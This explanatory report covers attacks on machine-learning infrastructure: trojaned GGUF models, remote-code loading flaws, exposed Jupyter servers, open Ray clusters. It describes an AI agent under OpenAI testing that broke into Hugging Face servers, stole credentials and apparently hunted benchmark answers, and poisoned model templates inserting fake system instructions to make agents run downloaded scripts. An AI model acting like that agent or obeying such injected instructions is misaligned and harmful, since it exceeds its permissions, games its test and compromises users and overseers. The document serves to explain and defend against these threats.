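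An account called Mir2k published two of the models. Each file ended with a remote access trojan, a program that lets an outsider control the machine. The usual software doesn't read that part of the file, so the models worked normally. Mir2k uploaded them on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates. On 26 November, it replaced the templates with ones that contained a hidden instruction for the model to begin every answer with a command for the user to run. Running the command started the trojan, which stole browser passwords, recorded keystrokes and the webcam, and mined cryptocurrency when the computer was idle.

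The other three, from an account called timdedid, targeted people who let an AI agent run commands on their computer. When a common phrase appeared in the user's message, the template inserted a fake system instruction to download and run a script. The attack worked only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

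Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, according to the German news site KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). A copy of one was still available that day on Ollama, another site for downloading models, where it was listed with 173 downloads.

Researchers had described the method well before criminals used it. Pillar Security showed in July 2025 that a GGUF template could carry hidden instructions, and a later study tested the idea on 18 models. Düzgün knew of no earlier report of a poisoned template combined with a program hidden in the same file.

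Safer formats are probably part of the reason attackers started using GGUF, but they still use pickle too. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned*, last updated in July 2026, describes PyTorch files on Hugging Face that installed remote access trojans as soon as someone loaded them. GGUF also attracts thieves because many of its users run models on personal computers that hold their passwords and wallets.

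The safer format did make the attack harder. A malicious pickle file can take over a machine when loaded, whereas these GGUF files did nothing until a person or an agent ran a command. Safetensors would have prevented only half of Mir2k's method. Its loader refuses a file with extra data at the end, but safetensors models, like PyTorch ones, come with the same kind of template in a separate file.

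### Why a low rate is little comfort

Malicious GGUF models are rare. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the hub had 226,310 repositories with GGUF files on the day of the scan, so the five malicious ones made up about 1 in 45,000.

People don't pick models at random, and all five had names advertising them as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which means that someone has removed the model's safety training. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that more than 6,500 models on the hub had labels of this kind in July 2026. Five in 6,500 is 1 in 1,300, about 35 times the rate for GGUF repositories as a whole. The comparison is rough because the 6,500 figure is four months older and covers other formats too, but 1 in 1,300 is closer to the risk for somebody looking for an uncensored model. These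 users are also less likely to find a trustworthy source, because the original developer usually doesn't offer such a version and they must rely on whoever altered it.

Attackers choose names to attract as many of these users as possible. Mir2k had also created 12 empty repositories named after expected models, such as Qwen4-27B, presumably so that the first people to search for them would find Mir2k's page. The fake Privacy Filter was one repository among millions, but it topped the trending list for some hours. Users' risk depends on the share of downloads that are malicious, which can be far higher than the share of repositories that are.

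The rate also comes from a count on a single day, so it leaves out everything that Hugging Face had already removed, including most of the Qwen2 impostors. Düzgün's scan seems to have looked for poisoned templates and hidden data, so it might have missed a malicious script or pickle file.

The five models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November. The headline of Düzgün's article calls these downloads victims, though the text correctly explains that the hub counts downloads, not people. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) attributes 1,488 and 458 downloads to Mir2k's two models and 482 to the other three. Anyone who downloaded a Mir2k model before 26 November got the trojan without the template that led users to start it. Later downloaders were at risk only if they used Windows and ran the command. Nobody knows how many did, and the number could be close to zero.

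Düzgün treats the download count as an upper limit on the number of people affected. That is nearly right, but the count leaves out people who got the file from Ollama or from a colleague. A single download can also do a lot of damage if it ends up on a company's server, as the nine machines that began mining together suggest.

### How much the scanners catch

Because malicious models are rare, even a good scanner will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a scanner catches all five of the malicious GGUF repositories and wrongly flags only one harmless repository in a thousand. It will flag about 226 harmless repositories, so 98% of its warnings will be wrong.

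JFrog (2025) examined all the models on Hugging Face that pickle scanning had marked as unsafe and judged more than 96% of them harmless. One was a test file with a name indicating that it was benign and that any detection would be a false positive. Scanners had marked more than 28,000 other models as merely "suspicious", including a legitimate one with three million downloads a month. JFrog was launching a rival scanner at the time and had an incentive to make the existing ones look bad, but Hugging Face makes a milder version of the same point in *Third-party scanner*, which says that code inside model weights "is not always malicious".

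Another company, Protect AI, had scanned more than four million models by May 2026 and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them, according to The Next Web (2026). That is about 1 model in 77, hundreds of times the rate of malicious models that Düzgün found. Some of the gap is expected because the two searches covered different things. But users who assume that a popular model with a warning is harmless will usually be right, and they may keep assuming this when a warning is real.

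Scanners also miss malicious files. *Models Are Codes* (2024), a study of malicious code on model hubs, traced both kinds of error to the main tools' reliance on looking mostly for particular libraries and function calls, without analysing what the code would do. An ordinary function can be harmless in one model and dangerous in another, so a list of names will always misclassify some. Researchers at Checkmarx found functions that could run code but were missing from Picklescan's blacklist, according to ReversingLabs. JFrog's own scanner found 25 malicious models on the hub that the other scanners had missed, IT Brief New Zealand reported.

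A blacklist, unlike the allowlist in PyTorch's restricted loader, violates Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults. But a hub that marked every unfamiliar function as dangerous would raise even more false alarms than it does now.

The scanners did poorly in the incidents of 2026. When halaali198 found the fake Qwen2 model in March, three days after its upload, every scanner on the hub had either passed it or not yet finished. The hub's scanners also missed the Qwen2 impostor with 28,412 downloads. Antipov explains that they checked for known malware and risky file formats, and did not detect what the Python script was doing. The AI agent's second model triggered no warning. According to ThreatRoundup, antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the live GGUF files.

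These cases probably make scanners look worse than they are, because security companies publicise the attacks that existing tools missed, and malicious files that a scanner catches within minutes rarely make the news. No figure exists for how many files are caught that quickly. The cases do show that Hugging Face often depends on outsiders to find malicious models, though it usually acts within a day or two once they are found. Most of the harm is likely to happen before anyone notices, and an attacker who loses an account can open another.

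Users may download a model despite a correct warning. In 2024, JFrog noted that Hugging Face let users download models it had marked as unsafe, leaving the decision to them, much as PyTorch's maintainers had done. Hugging Face has said that it could ban pickle, do nothing, or make pickle as safe as possible, and it chose to make it safer. A ban would have kept out the nullifAI models and most of those that JFrog found in 2024, along with many harmless ones. It would not have stopped the fake Privacy Filter, the scripts in the Qwen2 campaign or the GGUF trojans.

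## Code that runs when a model or dataset is loaded, and the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

The Qwen2 campaign worked without pickle because Hugging Face's libraries can run ordinary Python files from a model's repository. Hugging Face built this feature so researchers could share models and datasets that its libraries did not yet support. The company's own servers also opened files that strangers uploaded, and in July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to break into those servers.

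### Why researchers put code in repositories

Weights need a program to arrange them into a model and do the calculations. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models and many other kinds, contains programs for the well-known model designs, called architectures. According to Pluto Security's *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, when a user runs the one line of code that loads a model, the library downloads the model's settings file and weights, picks the matching architecture and returns a model ready to run.

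When a researcher invents a new architecture, the library has no code for it. The maintainers could add the code, but users would have to wait for the next release. The researcher can instead upload a Python file next to the weights, and other people can load the model the same day.

Diffusers, the company's library for models that generate images, video and sound, works in much the same way. It joins components into a pipeline, where one might prepare the user's prompt and another might turn the model's output into pixels. Zaban and Shani (2026) explain in *FaceHugger*, a report for the security company Zafran, that the library comes with many pipelines but some models need their own. The settings file of such a model names a Python file in the repository, and Diffusers builds the pipeline from that file.

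Research datasets are even less uniform than models, since each group arranges its files as it likes. So a third library, Datasets, let publishers include a loading script, a Python file that turned the raw files into a table. The script for CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news text with the names of people and places marked, let researchers load the collection without learning how its creators had arranged the files.

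### What a user agrees to

The trust_remote_code setting controls whether the libraries run these files. It is off by default in Transformers and Diffusers. If a Diffusers model needs its own code and the user has not turned the setting on, loading stops with an error message that gives the file's name, a link to it, and instructions for allowing it to run. This default follows Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe principle, which PyTorch's old default did not.

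A user who turns the setting on lets the file's code do anything the user could do on that machine, including reading passwords and keys. The library doesn't inspect or isolate the code, so the only safeguard is for the user to read the file. Many users probably skip this because they want to try the model and the error message shows them what to type.

Even users who read the code first may later run code they haven't read. Unless they tie the download to one saved version, the library fetches the latest, and the author can change the file at any time. Zaban and Shani found that Transformers could sometimes run a newer version of the code than the one it had started to load. It printed a warning but ran the code anyway. In practice, turning on trust_remote_code means trusting the author's future changes too, and that nobody else gets into the author's account.

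### How Datasets dropped loading scripts

The Datasets library used to run loading scripts without requiring the user's permission. Hugging Face then announced in the documentation that the next major release would turn them off by default, and that users who needed a script would have to set trust_remote_code. On the same page, it advised publishers that they probably didn't need a script if their data was in a common format such as CSV, JSON, images or audio.

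Version 4.0.0 removed both the scripts and the setting. It was in use by mid-July 2025, when Hugging Face (2025) had to fix another of its projects that could no longer load HellaSwag, a widely used test of common-sense reasoning.

Researchers quickly noticed that dataset scripts had stopped working. In a forum thread called *Cannot load Conll2003*, someone who could no longer load that standard dataset learned that they could switch to a copy without a script or go back to an older version of the library. In *Dataset scripts are no longer supported*, another user, who had relied on a script to prepare data, was also advised to install a version below 4.0.0. Installing an older version quickly fixes the problem, but it also lets the library run strangers' scripts again. Developers who turned off PyTorch's new restriction to keep a library working gave up a similar protection.

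Hugging Face could remove scripts from Datasets because a publisher can run the script once and upload the finished table. This is harder for models because every user's machine has to perform the architecture's calculations. Until the library includes the code for those calculations, it has to come from the model's author. This is probably why the model libraries kept trust_remote_code.

### Flaws that bypassed consent in 2026

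Companies write security policies around trust_remote_code, and Pluto Security calls it the foundation of Hugging Face's security model. In 2026, researchers disclosed several flaws that let a malicious repository run code even when the user had left the setting off.

CVE-2026-4372, the flaw Pluto Security found in Transformers, affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on machines that also had kernels, an optional package that speeds up some calculations. Hugging Face fixed it in version 5.3.0, released on 4 March 2026. MITRE (2026), which runs the CVE catalogue, published the record on 24 May and lists every version before 5.3.0 as affected. Pluto Security's narrower range is more convincing because the company traced the faulty code to the release that introduced it.

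The flaw had no effect without the kernels package, which was downloaded about 1.7 million times in the six months before the fix. That number is a better guide to how many installations were exposed than Pluto Security's count of about 232 million downloads of the affected versions in the same period. Pluto Security objects that the package is most common on servers with graphics processors, where a break-in would do the most damage. That may be right, but it concerns the harm per victim rather than the number of victims. An attacker also had to get someone to load a malicious model.

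Users were slow to upgrade. Fixed versions took 32 days to overtake vulnerable ones in weekly downloads, and vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of downloads nearly three months after the fix. Pluto Security blames the release notes, which gave the fix little prominence. The CVE record would have alerted more people, but it was published more than eleven weeks after the fix.

OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes another flaw in how Transformers 5.2.0 loaded LightGlue models. A setting in the downloaded repository could override the user's own, so the repository author's code ran even if the user had explicitly refused it.

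Three more CVEs in Diffusers, which people download about seven million times a month, allowed a repository to run code without the user's consent. Zaban and Shani reported two of them, CVE-2026-44827 and CVE-2026-45804, to Hugging Face on 19 March. The GitHub user Vancir reported the problems behind the third, CVE-2026-44513. According to GCVE's *GHSA-98H9-4798-4Q5V* (2026), it worked whether the user had refused remote code or left the default setting unchanged. CVE-2026-45804 depended on timing, which made it harder to exploit, and is rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity, compared with 8.8 for the other two. Hugging Face fixed all three in version 0.38.0 at the end of April, and Zafran published the full report on 27 July.

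The Diffusers flaws had the same cause: the library checked for consent early in loading but ran the code later, so any code the check missed could still run. Version 0.38.0 moved the check to the step that loads the code. Saltzer and Schroeder also had a principle for this, complete mediation, which requires a system to check every access.

These flaws were bugs, and the default itself was safe. Pluto Security and Zafran demonstrated them on their own machines, which is weaker evidence of harm than a record of real attacks, and the Qwen2 campaign didn't need them. But the flaws show that letting repositories carry code creates a lasting risk. As with PyTorch's restricted loader, a single oversight can undo the protection.

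### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's servers also open datasets. After someone uploads one, a background program called a worker processes it so that visitors can, for example, search it on the website. The workers seem to have used the same Datasets library as researchers. In *don't mention the script if trust_remote_code=False*, a developer called severo (2024) quoted an error message from a dataset on the hub that appears to come from that library running inside a worker.

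A consent setting is little help here because it relies on a person deciding whether to load something, and a worker automatically loads whatever arrives without anyone reading the code first.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an intruder had used a malicious dataset to exploit two weaknesses in this processing. The company at first called one of them a "remote-code dataset loader", which sounds like the old loading scripts. It published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The summary of that account, quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), places both weaknesses in a loader controlled by a dataset's configuration. One weakness let the intruder read files on the worker, including secret keys, and the other let the intruder run code there.

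The intruder was an AI agent whose hacking ability OpenAI was testing, and Hugging Face believes it was trying to steal the answers to the test.

The first recorded action was at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and the last at 14:14 UTC on 13 July. An interactive replay by Hugging Face puts the total at 17,613 actions. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* dates 7,677 of them, or 44%, to Saturday 11 July. The total overstates the activity inside Hugging Face because it includes preparation on other companies' systems. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that most of the actions failed.

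Hugging Face used AI models to reconstruct the events from the logs. It began with commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and ran it on its own machines. Open sharing therefore helped the defenders too, and running the model locally kept the credentials recorded in the logs inside the company.

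The damage grew late on 11 July because of an account setup error unrelated to datasets. One credential the intruder stole belonged to an account shared by several internal systems. According to noze, the error had given this account full administrator rights, so the credential gave the intruder control of several of the company's clusters.

Several security systems sent alerts during the attack, noze adds, but nothing connected them or raised their priority at the time. Hugging Face said in its first disclosure that correlating such signals exposed the break-in. Both accounts can be true if the signals were connected late. Much of the activity took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since arranged for serious alerts to reach a member of staff within minutes on any day.

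### What the intruder reached

The intruder opened five datasets belonging to the hub's users. The datasets' names and files suggested a link to ExploitGym, the test that OpenAI was running, or to a similar one called CyberGym. The only customer records the intruder read were operational data about dataset searches. The intruder also obtained several of the company's credentials and read one of its internal databases without changing it.

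The intruder had gained permission to change some of Hugging Face's source code. Transformers alone receives about 146 million downloads a month, so a malicious change to it could have spread much further than any fake model. The company's review found no unauthorised changes to the code, and its published software packages and container images matched the expected versions. It also found no changes to the public models, datasets or Spaces, which are small applications that users host on the hub.

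Dubach cautions in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that network logs showing no bulk copying do not prove that nothing left, and that an unaltered package does not mean the intruder was unable to alter it. The account also comes largely from Hugging Face, the victim. The company hired outside forensic specialists, but noze points out that no independent analysis had come out by the time of the July timeline. However, Hugging Face published its embarrassing mistakes along with the reassuring findings, which makes its account more credible.

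The damage was limited partly because of what the intruder wanted. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, told Forlini that every destructive command the intruder sent to the cloud provider was in a mode that only simulates the result. Someone with the same access who wanted to sabotage the hub could have done far more damage.

Hugging Face closed both weaknesses in its dataset processing, rebuilt the machines the intruder had controlled and replaced the affected credentials. It began replacing other secrets as a precaution and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. It also blocked programs in the clusters from reaching the cloud service that issues credentials to machines, a restriction noze says was missing before the attack. The company advised users to replace their access tokens and reported the break-in to law enforcement.

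### Research convenience and ordinary mistakes

Chizhik (2026) argues in *Hugging Face Hacked* that both weaknesses used in the breach came from features meant to make datasets easier to use. One involved HDF5, a format for scientific data. Hugging Face had advertised in its *Releases* that the Datasets library could load HDF5 files "in one line of code". For anyone with an account, the hub automatically did work that each researcher would otherwise have had to do.

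Zaban and Shani see the same error in the breach and in the flaws they found in Diffusers. Developers treat the contents of a repository as passive data, although a configuration file can influence which files a program opens and what code it runs. A worker that follows a dataset's configuration therefore lets the uploader influence what it does, but datasets look especially harmless because people think of them as tables.

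The norms of open research explain why Hugging Face processed strangers' datasets automatically, but they don't explain the particular errors behind the breach. Chizhik wrote before the timeline came out, and no developer has explained publicly why the workers handled configurations as they did. Hugging Face also knew that datasets could be dangerous, since it had removed loading scripts from its library a year earlier. Any website that converts uploaded documents can have similar flaws, and SC Media's *Why human speed defense has failed* places these ones in "ordinary isolation and data-processing code". They look like bugs rather than insecure defaults, because honest users had no need for a dataset that could read the server's secret keys.

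The shared account's administrator rights and the workers' access to credentials they did not need were plain cloud misconfigurations that could have happened in any industry. Rapid7 recommends giving such workers as few permissions as possible and separating them from other systems, which is standard advice for any company. Tailscale, whose private-network software the intruder reached with a stolen key, wrote that safer defaults could have reduced the risk. Its product is not specific to machine learning research, so insecure defaults evidently occur outside the field too.

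If the shared account had been limited to the rights it needed, the malicious dataset would still have exposed the secrets on a worker, but the intruder would probably have gained control of fewer systems. Without the dataset flaws, the account's excessive rights might have gone unnoticed for longer. They could still have led to harm, because an intruder that persists through thousands of failed attempts may well find another way in.

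Chizhik proposes that companies treat machines that process outside data like CI runners, which automatically build and test the code programmers submit. Software companies already expect CI runners to run code they haven't read, so they have reason to isolate them and keep valuable credentials off them. The same precautions would limit the damage from the next flaw in any dataset format.

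## Jupyter notebooks open to the internet

Unlike Hugging Face's workers, a notebook server is designed to run whatever code a visitor types. Jupyter, the most popular notebook software, did not require a login by default until December 2016. This was fairly safe while the server accepted connections only from the computer it ran on. When researchers moved their notebooks to rented machines and opened them to the internet, criminals used the servers for cryptocurrency mining, ransomware and attacks on other people's databases.

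### A web page that controls a computer

A Jupyter server passes a user's code to a separate program called a kernel, which runs it and returns the result. The user can also run operating system commands from the notebook or from a terminal on the same web page. Help Net Security's *Jupyter Notebook unwittingly opens huge server security hole* explains that a visitor to an open server gets all the permissions of the person who started it. The visitor can therefore read or delete that person's files and use any credentials stored there.

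Project Jupyter's *Security in the Jupyter notebook server* says that "the whole point of Jupyter is arbitrary code execution" and that the developers don't want to limit what a notebook can do. A server that refused some kinds of code would be much less useful for research, so security depends on who can reach the server.

Jupyter grew out of IPython, a tool for working interactively in Python that Fernando Pérez started in 2001 as a physics graduate student. The notebook became a separate package in 2015, in what Project Jupyter's *Notebook 4.1 release* (2016) calls "the big split". Its developers designed the notebook server for one person. By default, it accepts connections only from the same computer, according to Project Jupyter's guide *Running a notebook server*. The guide also describes how to open the server to a network, but only for "someone who wants remote access to their personal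 machine". It directs groups to JupyterHub, which starts and manages a separate server for each user.

The developers had considered attacks by strangers, but mainly attacks through files. Since IPython 2.0, opening someone else's notebook has not run its code, and any scripts in its saved output stay inactive until the user reruns the notebook or marks it as trusted. A colleague's notebook is untrusted too, which is a nuisance for collaborators. Project Jupyter calls marking it by hand "annoying, but easy" and acknowledges that "security is always at odds with convenience". So Jupyter put safety ahead of easy sharing for notebook files well before it required a login for the server. The developers probably expected people to exchange notebooks with strangers but run servers only for use on their own computers.

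### From laptops to rented machines

Neural networks train much faster on graphics processors, which many researchers rent from a cloud provider. The notebook server then runs on the provider's machine while the browser runs on the researcher's laptop, so the local-only default blocks the researcher's connection as well as everyone else's.

Users can reach a notebook on a remote server through an SSH tunnel, an encrypted connection that makes the server appear to be on their laptop. This is secure but awkward. *The SDSC Satellite Reverse Proxy Service for Launching Secure Jupyter Notebooks* (2025), which describes a system at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, notes that some users need a second tunnel through an intermediate machine. Users can instead make the server accept connections from any address and open a port in the provider's firewall. Jupyter's guide tells them to set a password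 and turn on encryption first, but before version 4.3 the server worked without either.

University courses taught students to open their servers to the internet. In 2018, COMPSCI 682's *Google Cloud Tutorial* had students reserve a permanent internet address for a rented machine and add a firewall rule that let Jupyter traffic in. In *Jupyter on Google Cloud Engine*, Ginestra (2017) asked the Jupyter forum about a server set up from the instructions for CS231n, a Stanford course. The startup messages in the post show that the server started despite a warning that it was listening on all addresses without authentication, which was "highly insecure and not recommended". Ginestra may have missed a step, so the course isn't necessarily to blame, but a student following instructions has little reason to stop at a warning when the server runs anyway.

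### The DataGravity count and the access token

In December 2016, the security company DataGravity used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to find more than 350 Jupyter servers that let anyone in without a password (l33tdawg, 2017, *Jupyter Notebooks unwittingly open huge server security hole*). Help Net Security repeats this figure but also gives 481 for December, perhaps because DataGravity searched more than once. The same search on 24 January 2017 returned 632 servers, 467 of them in the United States. Most were on Amazon's cloud, and others were at universities such as Strasbourg, which fits the explanation that researchers had moved their notebooks off their own machines.

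In the same month, Jupyter turned on an access token by default in version 4.3.0, according to Project Jupyter's *Jupyter notebook changelog*. The project's GitHub release list dates that version to 8 December. Version 4.3.1 followed on 21 December and fixed a flaw that let a malicious web page start kernels, but not run code in them, on a visitor's own notebook server. Project Jupyter's *Security release* (2016) announced the two versions together.

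DataGravity reported the open servers to the CVE system on 13 December, five days after version 4.3.0 came out, so that report can't have prompted the change. The company might have contacted the developers earlier, but neither side's account mentions it. Jupyter's documentation gives only a general reason for the token, which is that anyone with access to the server can run any code.

The token is a long random string that the server generates when it starts. People working on their own computer rarely notice it because Jupyter opens the browser already logged in, but those connecting from elsewhere have to paste the token, or a link containing it, from the server's startup messages. Before version 4.3, opening the server to the network gave control of the machine to anyone who could reach it. With the new default, this happened only if the owner also switched off the token.

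The number of open servers kept rising for at least the first few weeks. This is weak evidence against the token, which could not protect anyone still running an older version. Shodan may also have found servers it had missed in December.

### Users who switched the token off

Two days after the release, Necromuralist (2016) asked the Jupyter forum how to get rid of the token, in a thread titled *How Do You Disable Authentication*. The token had broken a tool for using notebooks inside the Emacs text editor. Thomas Kluyver, a Jupyter developer, replied that anyone who disabled it would "reopen the hole it closes". Necromuralist had a fair case, because the server and the editor ran on the same computer and nobody else had an account on it. In a last message, Necromuralist reported that logging in with the token worked in a browser and that fixes for the editor tool were under way. But the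 thread has had more than 5,000 views, and some of those readers were probably running servers that strangers could reach.

Even a local server is not completely safe without a login. A malicious website can sometimes trick a visitor's browser into sending commands to programs on the visitor's own computer, an attack called DNS rebinding. Google researchers found that this worked against a file-sharing program. In *More on DNS rebinding*, Kluyver (2018) argued that their finding supported the decision to turn the token on by default, "even though it's inconvenient in some situations". He proposed also checking the address the browser had asked for. Lawrence D'Oliveiro replied that people ignore big warnings, a view that Ginestra's server supports in a small way, and suggested putting the word "insecure" in the name of the setting that would turn the check off.

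Jupyter added the check in version 5.6.0, though according to Project Jupyter's *Changelog* it was off at first because of problems on Macs. Users soon learned to bypass this check too. In *Jupyter notebook KeyError*, a thread on the forum of fast.ai, which runs a popular machine learning course, a user who wanted to reach the notebook without an SSH tunnel fixed an error by making the server accept connections from anywhere and relaxing the new check. Neither change affects the token, so the notebook would still have required a login unless the user had also disabled the token. The new default helps such users most, because they want remote access and don't particularly object to a login.

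Some users want to remove the login. Project Jupyter's *Public Notebooks and Security* (2017) opens with the plea "don't disable notebook authentication!", which suggests that enough people were doing it to worry the developers. Four years later, TechOverflow's *How to disable Jupyter Token Authentication* (2021) gave the instructions in a few lines, warned that anyone who could reach the server would get in, and recommended adding some other login on a public network. Jupyter still lets users switch off authentication, though its current documentation, *Security in the Jupyter Server*, advises against it unless another part of their system controls access. That exception is reasonable, since a company may already make its staff log in before they reach the notebook, but Jupyter can't tell whether such a system exists and has to rely on the owner to make sure one is in place.

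Jupyter also made passwords easier to use. Version 5.0 let users set one with a single command, and from version 5.3 they could replace the token with a password on the login page. This probably helped more than another warning would have, because the token changes every time the server restarts, which is one reason people are tempted to remove it.

### What attackers did with open notebooks

Criminals can use these machines to mine cryptocurrency because their owners have paid for powerful processors. In March 2021, Montoro and Silva (2021) reported in *Jupyter Notebooks for fun and cryptomining* that they had found Jupyter machines that criminals had turned into miners. They had noticed that criminals favoured services built to handle large volumes of data. Help Net Security's *Jupyter Notebooks targeted by cryptojackers* describes another mining campaign, found by the security company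 Cado. After getting into an open notebook, the attacker used Jupyter's own terminal to look around and install the malicious program. The attacker didn't need to break any protection, because Jupyter provides the terminal for the owner's convenience.

Aqua Security, a company that studies attacks on cloud systems, reported what it called the first ransomware written in Python to target Jupyter notebooks. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment to restore them. The company considers data scientists attractive targets because their employers give them broad access to both test and live systems.

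Attackers can also use an open notebook to harm people who have never used Jupyter. Aqua Security ran a honeypot, a decoy server meant to attract attackers, and an attacker used it to run a script for deleting databases. The script listed 1,354 internet addresses as targets, and a second script three days later listed another 15. The company linked both to Meow, a campaign that had begun wiping unprotected databases three years earlier. The lists don't show how many databases the scripts destroyed. The attacker left the notebook itself alone, so a real owner might not have noticed anything.

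In November 2024, Paganini reported in *Unsecured JupyterLab and Jupyter Notebooks servers abused for illegal streaming* that attackers had used open servers to copy live sports broadcasts and show them on illegal sites. Aqua's researchers had discovered this too. Criminals could still find enough open servers to make the search worthwhile almost eight years after Jupyter introduced the token.

Data theft is harder to document. *Jupyter Notebook Attacks Taxonomy* (2024) lists it among the main threats to notebooks, alongside ransomware, mining and misconfiguration, and warns that attackers may want unpublished research. But most publicly described attacks used the victim's computer rather than their data. This may be partly because thefts go unnoticed. Mining slows the machine down and ransomware comes with a demand for money, but copying a folder leaves the original in place. The taxonomy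 adds that Jupyter's encrypted, fast-changing network traffic is hard to inspect even with advanced monitoring tools.

### How many servers are still open

Dark Reading's *Data Scientists, Watch Out*, written after Aqua's ransomware report, cites Shodan scans that found about 10,000 Jupyter servers, less than 1% of them open to anyone. That is fewer than 100 open servers, some of which may have been honeypots. DataGravity had found 632 in January 2017, when Jupyter was far less popular. The two searches may have used different methods, and cloud companies had begun to offer ready-made notebooks with their own logins, so the token can't explain the whole drop. But such a large drop would be hard to explain if most owners had switched the token off.

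There appears to be no public count of open servers from 2025 or 2026. The closest is a 2026 page from Bitsight, a company that scans the whole internet. *Project Jupyter Jupyterlab Global Footprint* lists 61 observations of JupyterLab, Jupyter's newer interface, but it doesn't count servers without a login. Two flaws disclosed in 2026 each appeared in 24 observations, which shows that outdated software is also a problem.

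### Flaws that a login does not stop

A login protects a server only if the software enforces it everywhere. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025) examined security fixes in the software that runs notebooks and found that the most common flaws were failures of protection mechanisms, followed by faulty access control. Such flaws are easier to exploit now that many organisations run notebooks in the cloud or on shared networks.

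Pluto Security found an example in an add-on that connects AI agents to Jupyter. Its developers had put a login check on the main function, then added two more functions without one. One of these let any caller redirect the add-on to a notebook server of their choice. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-366* describes a flaw in Jupyter's own server, fixed in version 2.20.0. If a logged-in user viewed a malicious notebook as a converted web page, code hidden in the notebook could send the token to the attacker. Jupyter's rule that opening a stranger's notebook should never run its code was supposed to prevent this.

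Attackers can move quickly once they find such a bug. *Human Attacker Hits Machine-Speed Exploitation of Marimo RCE* (Mascellino, September 2026) describes a human attacker who exploited a flaw in Marimo, a rival notebook. The attacker got from the notebook to an SSH bastion, the gateway through which administrators enter a private network, in eight seconds. The owner had not switched off any protection, so a better default would not have helped.

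The San Diego Supercomputer Center, whose policies treat a notebook as "a backdoor into the user's account", made secure access less awkward, since that awkwardness leads users to open their servers to the internet. Its Satellite service puts an encrypted gateway with a token in front of each notebook and gives the user a single link to paste into a browser. This takes less effort than an SSH tunnel, so the centre's users have little reason to choose a riskier method. Researchers who rent their own machines have to find or build something similar.

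## Ray clusters without authentication

An intruder can take over many machines at once through an open compute cluster, but usually only one through an open notebook. In June 2020, Microsoft reported that attackers had installed cryptocurrency miners on dozens of clusters running Kubeflow, a set of tools for machine learning jobs. By default, users could reach Kubeflow's dashboard, the web page that controls it, only from inside the cluster, but some owners had opened it to the internet, probably for convenience. Ray, another system for running jobs on clusters, had no login for its dashboard until November 2025, and attackers hijacked hundreds of Ray clusters.

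### How Ray spreads work over many machines

An ordinary Python program runs on one machine, so a researcher who wants to try 200 settings for a model may have to try them one after another. To use more machines, the researcher would have to copy the code and data to each one, start the runs, collect the results and deal with any crashes. Ray automates this. The researcher marks a function as one that can run elsewhere and calls it almost as usual. Ray sends each call to a machine with free processors and returns the result.

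Robert Nishihara, Philipp Moritz and colleagues built Ray at the RISELab, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. In 2019 some of them founded Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray. The project joined the PyTorch Foundation in autumn 2025. In the Linux Foundation's *PyTorch Foundation Welcomes Ray*, Nishihara described the goal as making distributed computing "as straightforward as writing Python code".

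Users can also send a whole job to a running cluster through the Jobs API, a web address on the same server as the dashboard. A job can be any command the machines can run. According to Ray's *Security* page, the software cannot distinguish an experiment from an intruder's malware, so it runs both in the same way. Ray also moves Python objects between machines with an extended form of pickle, so even the data can carry code. Running submitted code is Ray's purpose, as it is for a Jupyter notebook, so a cluster's security depends on who can submit a job.

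### Five reported flaws and four fixes

The security company Bishop Fox (2023) reported three flaws in Ray to Anyscale on 28 August 2023. Another company, Protect AI, had been collecting reports about Ray from independent researchers, the earliest from July 2022. Five flaws appeared in the CVE catalogue in November 2023. On 30 November, Anyscale announced in *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) that it had fixed four of them. One of the four let a badly formed web request run commands on the server.

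The fifth, CVE-2023-48022, was the missing login. Anyone who could reach the dashboard could submit jobs, delete other people's jobs and read the cluster's files. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), includes a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, but also a "disputed" tag and a note that Ray's maker, Anyscale, considers the report irrelevant. Anyscale did not regard the missing login as a vulnerability or even a bug.

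Security researchers did not all agree with Bishop Fox either. Bryce Bearchell sent two reports of the same behaviour to Protect AI's bounty platform at about the same time, and the platform closed both because Anyscale said the behaviour was intended. Protect AI did not list the missing login as a flaw, even though it published a working attack that relied on it.

### Anyscale's case for having no login

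Anyscale described Ray as "arbitrary remote code execution (RCE) as-a-service". It drew the security boundary around the whole cluster, so anyone inside could run any code, and the owner had to keep everyone else out with a firewall or a private network. By this reasoning, most dashboard bugs matter little, because anyone who could exploit them could submit a job instead.

The developers had documented this assumption. An undated older version of Ray's *Security* page told users to run clusters on a secure network with no ports open to the public. This protected clusters from strangers on the internet, but if an owner didn't do it, the resulting exposure was not caused by a bug that could be fixed in the code.

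Anyscale also feared, reasonably, that a login would give users a false sense of security and lead them to neglect the network around the cluster. Ray has no access controls between people who share a cluster, so a login would keep outsiders out but would not protect one project from another. The token that Ray eventually introduced never expires and, according to Ray's documentation, travels unencrypted unless the owner adds encryption. Relying on this token alone to protect a cluster on the internet would be a considerable risk. Platform vendors can also provide the protection that Anyscale had in mind, as Red Hat does by isolating Ray clusters by default in OpenShift AI.

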